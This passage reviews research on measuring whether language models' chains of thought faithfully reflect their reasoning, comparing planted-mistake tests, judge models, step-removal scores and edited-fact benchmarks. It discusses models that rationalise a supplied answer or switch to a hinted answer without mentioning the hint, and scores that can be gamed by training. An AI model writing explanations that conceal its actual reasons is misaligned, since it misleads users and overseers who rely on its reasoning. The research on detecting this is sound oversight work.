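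When a model changes its approach and then succeeds, the change may have contributed little to the success. Bulut cut chains of thought from two small models at many points and compared continuing from each point with starting again on the same total number of tokens. Bulut credited the earlier reasoning only if continuing succeeded at least 75% of the time, continuing beat starting again by at least 50 percentage points, and fresh starts of 4,096 tokens succeeded less than 75% of the time. Apart from problems the model could solve almost from the first token, only one of 178 combinations of model and problem met this standard. Most apparent breakthroughs came when the remaining work began to fit within the token limit.

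A phrase should therefore count as self-correction only if it follows an error and the later text replaces that error. To find out whether the correction affected the answer, an experimenter would have to alter or remove the correction and rerun the model.

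## How well the scores agree with judgements of faithfulness

Researchers can alter part of a chain and rerun the model to show that this part affected the answer, but they disagree about whether that measures faithfulness. Some have checked the scores against labels from people who read the chains, and others against models whose reasons for answering they had set themselves. These checks cover error tests much better than coherence. None tested a score like RQEval's, which counts contradictions between steps, so the evidence on coherence comes from related measures.

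### The case against tests of outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of faithfulness only measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They start from Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which concerns the process behind a prediction. The tests change the model's input and compare its outputs, without examining its weights or activations. But different processes could produce the same outputs. For example, a model might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, and the answer and explanation could still appear to agree. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

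The claim that consistency is not sufficient for faithfulness is easier to defend than the claim that it is necessary, since a chain can faithfully record an inconsistent process. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves point out that a model could contradict itself while using the same parameters throughout.

They extend their criticism to Lanham and colleagues' test, which plants mistakes in the chain. They note that this test assumes the model needs its chain, although the chains raised accuracy only slightly.

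They also ran eight tests on 11 open models, and the results often conflicted. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, gave answers that didn't change when its chain was altered, so on that task it failed every trial with a planted mistake and passed every trial in which the chain was only reworded. The tests therefore can't all be measuring the same thing, though one of them might still be measuring faithfulness.

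Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual defence of these tests in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. They argue that the steps of a faithful chain should causally affect the answer, so changing a step and checking whether the answer changes tests that link directly. This argument is partly convincing because the chain is also part of the model's input, so an error planted there interferes with how the model produces the answer.

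The intervention can establish only that the answer depends on a step, which is not enough for faithfulness, as the copied 32 in the triangle problem showed.

### How two experts labelled the chains

Shen and colleagues wanted labels for individual chains so they could check each score case by case. They had four models answer 378 questions from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biology part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. This produced more than 1,000 usable chains.

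Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds:

1. Each expert independently marked every chain as faithful or unfaithful, gave a confidence level, and named the reason and the steps at fault.
2. They discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and drew up a finer list of faults.
3. They checked each other's labels against that list and discarded any case they could not resolve.

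Their final agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. These figures were calculated after the discussion and the removal of unresolved cases, so two people working separately would probably agree less.

The experts were asked to ignore whether the answer was right and to judge whether the chain reflected the model's internal reasoning, using only the question, the chain and the answer. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful cases to post-hoc reasoning and 58% to gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps in the chain. The most common single fault, at 24%, was a skipped step.

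Under these criteria, the faithfulness label partly measures coherence. If a model switched from one conclusion to another and its chain recorded both without explaining the change, the experts would mark the chain as unfaithful, even though it could be an accurate record of the model's reasoning.

Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One TruthfulQA question is what "coma" originally stood for. In its chain of thought, the model explains that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concludes that it never stood for a phrase. It then picks the right option. The experts marked the chain unfaithful on the grounds that it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But the conclusion follows well enough, since a word borrowed from Greek is not an abbreviation.

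### Planted mistakes and judge models against the labels

Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods against these labels. The planted-mistake test counted a chain as unfaithful if the answer stayed the same after the mistake. A judge model read the whole chain and decided whether it was faithful. The table gives each method's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

| Model that wrote the chains | Planted mistakes, AQuA | Judge, AQuA | Planted mistakes, LogiQA | Judge, LogiQA |
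|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The planted-mistake scores agreed best with the experts' judgements on AQuA's algebra problems, though even there agreement depended heavily on the model. Agreement was between 0.10 and 0.32 on TruthfulQA, and between −0.15 and 0.28 on the biology questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that each step in algebra tends to depend on the one before, while a mistake planted in a factual answer is often in a side remark.

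The judge did better in every row, but some of its AQuA figures cannot be right, because the reported kappas are too high for the reported accuracies. Shen and colleagues report an accuracy of 63% for GPT-4o mini's chains, which with two labels allows a kappa of at most about 0.35. They report 79% for Qwen's chains, which allows at most about 0.60. The judge's lead is more reliable on LogiQA, where the figures are consistent with each other.

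The judge also had an advantage over the planted-mistake test because it read the same text as the experts and its prompt described the same two kinds of unfaithfulness. Its agreement with the experts may mostly show that a language model can apply the same criteria.

A second judge checked each step for errors, which is closer to measuring validity and coherence. It agreed less well with the experts (kappa 0.21 to 0.48 on AQuA and 0.17 to 0.34 on LogiQA). Finding faults in the steps is evidently a different task from predicting the experts' labels, even though some of those faults affect the labels.

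### A baseline that knows only whether the answer is wrong

In Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, the question is what such scores actually detect. The analysis uses a later release of the FaithCoT-Bench labels, with 1,303 chains:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

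The experts marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Checking only whether the answer was right therefore predicted the labels fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.696. A useful score should beat this baseline.

The next table compares the baseline with several scores on all chains, then separately on chains with wrong answers and chains with right answers. An AUROC above 0.5 means the score points in the direction its designers intended.

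| Score | All chains | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model (GPT-4o mini) | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |
| Knowing that the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Number of steps in the chain | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Longest link in a premise graph | 0.543 | 0.493 | 0.562 |
| Average entailment | 0.493 | – | – |
| Change in the likely answer from step to step | 0.374 | 0.519 | 0.341 |
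| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |

Only the judge clearly beat the baseline. Its figures cover all 1,303 chains, while the other figures cover 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The judge scored 0.771 on those 633 chains.

The two entailment scores are the most direct evidence here on coherence. A classifier estimated how well the question and the earlier steps supported each new step, which is a stricter test than checking for contradictions. The number of unsupported steps seemed to predict judgements of faithfulness slightly when the answer was right, but that number mostly reflects the length of the reasoning. The share of unsupported steps did no better than chance for right or wrong answers.

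That is a poor result for the measure, because its target label marks reasoning with gaps or contradictions as unfaithful. A classifier that detected only contradictions might do better, but nobody has tested one against these labels.

In an error test, Angdembay and colleagues corrupted the premise that most of the later reasoning depended on and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The results for faithful and unfaithful chains differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which they describe as a weak separation.

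### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

The step-removal score deletes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes:

step-removal score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

Here T is the number of steps, a is the model's answer and P is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A high score means the answer depends on many of the written steps, which the designers took as a sign of faithfulness.

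Suppose a model can easily work out the price of the pens and notebook. It gives 17 a probability of 0.98 after a three-step chain, and 0.97, 0.98 and 0.95 when each step is removed in turn. The score is the average drop, (0.01 + 0 + 0.03)/3, or about 0.01. A weaker model can't work out the price but has been told that the answer is 17, and it writes the same three steps as a justification. When the chain is scored without the hint in the input, removing each step lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.60. The score is (0.28 + 0.18 + 0.38)/3 = 0.28, so the rationalisation looks far more faithful than the real solution.

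Angdembay and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for their result. A model that has solved a problem can recover the answer when a step disappears, while a justification built around a given answer falls apart more easily. The average scores fit this account:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

The faithful chains with right answers stand out with the lowest score, and they make up more than half of the collection.

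The averages also suggest why the score fails on wrong answers. A model that gets a problem wrong probably can't solve it without the chain, so it relies on its written steps whether or not the experts trusted them. The average scores for the two labels therefore differ by only 0.026 on wrong answers, compared with 0.175 on right answers.

None of the algorithmic scores did detectably better than chance on wrong answers. Part of their success elsewhere came from detecting wrong answers, which doesn't help when every answer is wrong. A weak signal is still possible, because the confidence interval for step removal extends to an AUROC of 0.60 in the reversed direction.

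The judge could still judge faithfulness to some extent when the answer was wrong, but less well than the pooled score of 0.679 suggests. Within any single model's chains, it scored between 0.60 and 0.66. Its performance also varied by subject. On AQuA it did almost as well on wrong answers (0.88) as on right ones (0.91), but on TruthfulQA it fell to 0.60.

### A check with hints instead of experts

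Angdembay and colleagues repeated the step-removal test on chains labelled by the model's behaviour rather than by readers. They took maths problems that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, with a remark from the user suggesting the right answer. If the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they labelled the chain as hint-dependent. For comparison, they used problems the model had solved without help.

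The score again ranked pairs of chains in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the comparison chains come from problems the model could already solve, where one would expect missing steps to matter least.

The labels are also uncertain. Llama solved 59% of the hinted problems when it tried again without a hint, so some of its switches to the right answer may have happened by chance rather than because of the hint, and the chains behind them may have been genuine solutions.

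### What the experts' labels cannot settle

A low AUROC can mean that either the score or the labels are bad. In the pens example, both models wrote the same three steps, so experts who read only the text would have to give both chains the same label, although one records a calculation and the other a rationalisation. They would also label the sound chain as faithful if the model had recalled 17 from memory. A step-removal score might detect that the model didn't need the chain, but the comparison with the labels would treat this as an error.

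Parcalabescu and Frank follow Jacovi and Goldberg in rejecting human ratings, and say that a human study of faithfulness is currently impossible. Shen and colleagues accept that a model's internal process cannot be observed. They use visible faults as a practical substitute for it and leave the comparison with the model's internals to later work.

The link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers may also come partly from the labelling. Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the experts could see whether each answer was right, which might have made them more suspicious of chains with wrong answers. The labels have also changed between versions. In the collection that Shen and colleagues describe, 52% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, compared with 69% in the later release. The number of unfaithful chains with right answers fell from 185 to 107, although the collection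 grew.

A measure that does not use such labels found much less connection with correctness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, map which earlier steps are needed to justify each later one. They then estimate how much the model relies on the earlier steps when it writes:

unfaithful share = D₁ / D

D is the total information that the steps and the answer draw from earlier steps, and D₁ is the part that comes from steps outside their stated support. For example, D₁ would increase if the line giving the total cost depended on a remark about the colour of the pens that it didn't list as support. Introducing hidden dependence of this kind raised the score, as intended, but the score's association with wrong answers was weak or inconsistent.

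This score would not register an answer recalled from memory as unfaithful. If the question alone determines the answer, the answer draws no information from the chain and adds nothing to either quantity.

The experts' labels may reflect more than the surface of the text. On Llama's wrong answers, a probe on the activations predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.67, while a classifier trained on the text did no better than chance. The probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the judge's, and the two combined predicted the labels better than the judge's scores alone. But these results come from 144 chains from one model, and the same approach found nothing significant for Qwen's wrong answers.

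### Models with reasons the experimenters chose

Another approach is to edit the facts a model has learned, so that the experimenter knows the reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited a model in two ways so that both versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version might be edited to identify the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and the other to identify her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version but unfaithful to the second.

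They presented both explanations to one edited version and recorded which got the higher faithfulness score:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

A score that ranked the explanations at random would reach 0.5. The table shows results for planted mistakes and for a test in which a faithful chain should keep its answer after rewording.

| Task | Planted mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B | Planted mistakes, Gemma 2 9B | Rewording, Qwen2.5-7B | Rewording, Gemma 2 9B |
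|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Analogies | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Counting objects | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.440 | 0.550 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

Results for planted mistakes ranged from 0.41 to 0.60. Rewording was the most reliable method, but it beat chance significantly in only five of its eight results. No method beat chance significantly on the multi-step questions.

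The ground truth depends on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by supplying the false facts in the prompt. To check the edits, they measured how often an edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. This happened nearly always in fact checking but less than half the time in the analogies. The best planted-mistake results therefore come from the analogies, where the edits are least trustworthy. In fact checking, where the edits worked best, planted mistakes did no better than chance for Qwen and worse than chance for Gemma.

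The explanations in these experiments were also synthetic, so the results may not carry over to the chains that models write themselves. The scores were generally lower in a further test with explanations Qwen generated. Qwen often failed to mention the edited fact in analogies and counting problems.

Zaman and Srivastava recommend measuring how much the answer's probability changes, instead of only whether the answer changes. With the yes-or-no version, Qwen's diagnosticity for planted mistakes was between 0.07 and 0.15. These scores are low largely because the formula counts ties as failures, and two explanations tie whenever neither planted mistake changes the answer. The scores show that the yes-or-no version rarely separates two explanations, not that it usually scores the less faithful one higher.

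Angdembay and colleagues report a similar result from Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), who also used constructed ground truth and found AUROCs below 0.5 for several scores computed by altering the chain.

Constructed cases may differ from unfaithfulness that arises on its own. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models an answer and told them to justify it. Probes could distinguish the resulting chains from genuine solutions in every model, but probes trained on these chains did not transfer reliably to the experts' labels. Probes trained on Llama's hint-dependent maths chains transferred to its wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616, but the same experiment failed for Qwen. The most artificial cases were the easiest to detect and had the least in common with those the experts had marked.

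### Training a model on one score

If several scores measure faithfulness, training a model to do well on one should improve the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a method called FaithMATE. For each question, they sampled several chains from a model and picked the ones with the highest and lowest scores. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst, and measured all the scores again.

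The study used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the scores involve altering the chain of thought by planting a mistake, cutting it short, replacing it with filler or rewording it. Another involves changing the model's weights to make it unlearn the knowledge behind a step, then checking whether its answer changes.

Training on planted mistakes improved the other three chain-altering scores in 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA's science questions and 14 of 18 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues suspect that a model can answer OpenBookQA questions from memory and ignore the step with the mistake. The rewording score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. That makes some sense, because rewording rewards a model for keeping its answer, while planted mistakes reward it for changing the answer.

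Training on the weight-based score improved the text-based scores more reliably, with gains in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weight-based score is the better training target for broad gains.

Scores that improve together may still share a flaw, and Sun and colleagues say they did not set out to validate any of them. Most of the scores measure faithfulness as the drop in the answer's probability when the chain is damaged, and this drop can be larger if the model was more confident in its answer to begin with. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 6 to 8 percentage points after training, so greater confidence may explain part of the shared gains.

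The results from trained chains link the error tests to coherence. Sun and colleagues found that the gains shared by several chain-altering scores came mostly from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. In one example, Qwen correctly chose a spa trip as a good strategy for improving health, both before and after training. Before training, its chain argued that a spa trip might not improve health. Afterwards, it cited a fact supplied with the question, that rest is good for health. The second chain is more coherent, but the model may have reached its answer in the same way both times.

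Some gains on one test did not carry over to others. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on planted mistakes, its score on the planted-mistake test roughly doubled on OpenBookQA, from 0.097 to 0.191. Its score for chains cut short barely changed, from 0.121 to 0.119, and its rewording score moved further from the ideal value of zero. Reporting only the planted-mistake score would make the model's chains look about twice as faithful.
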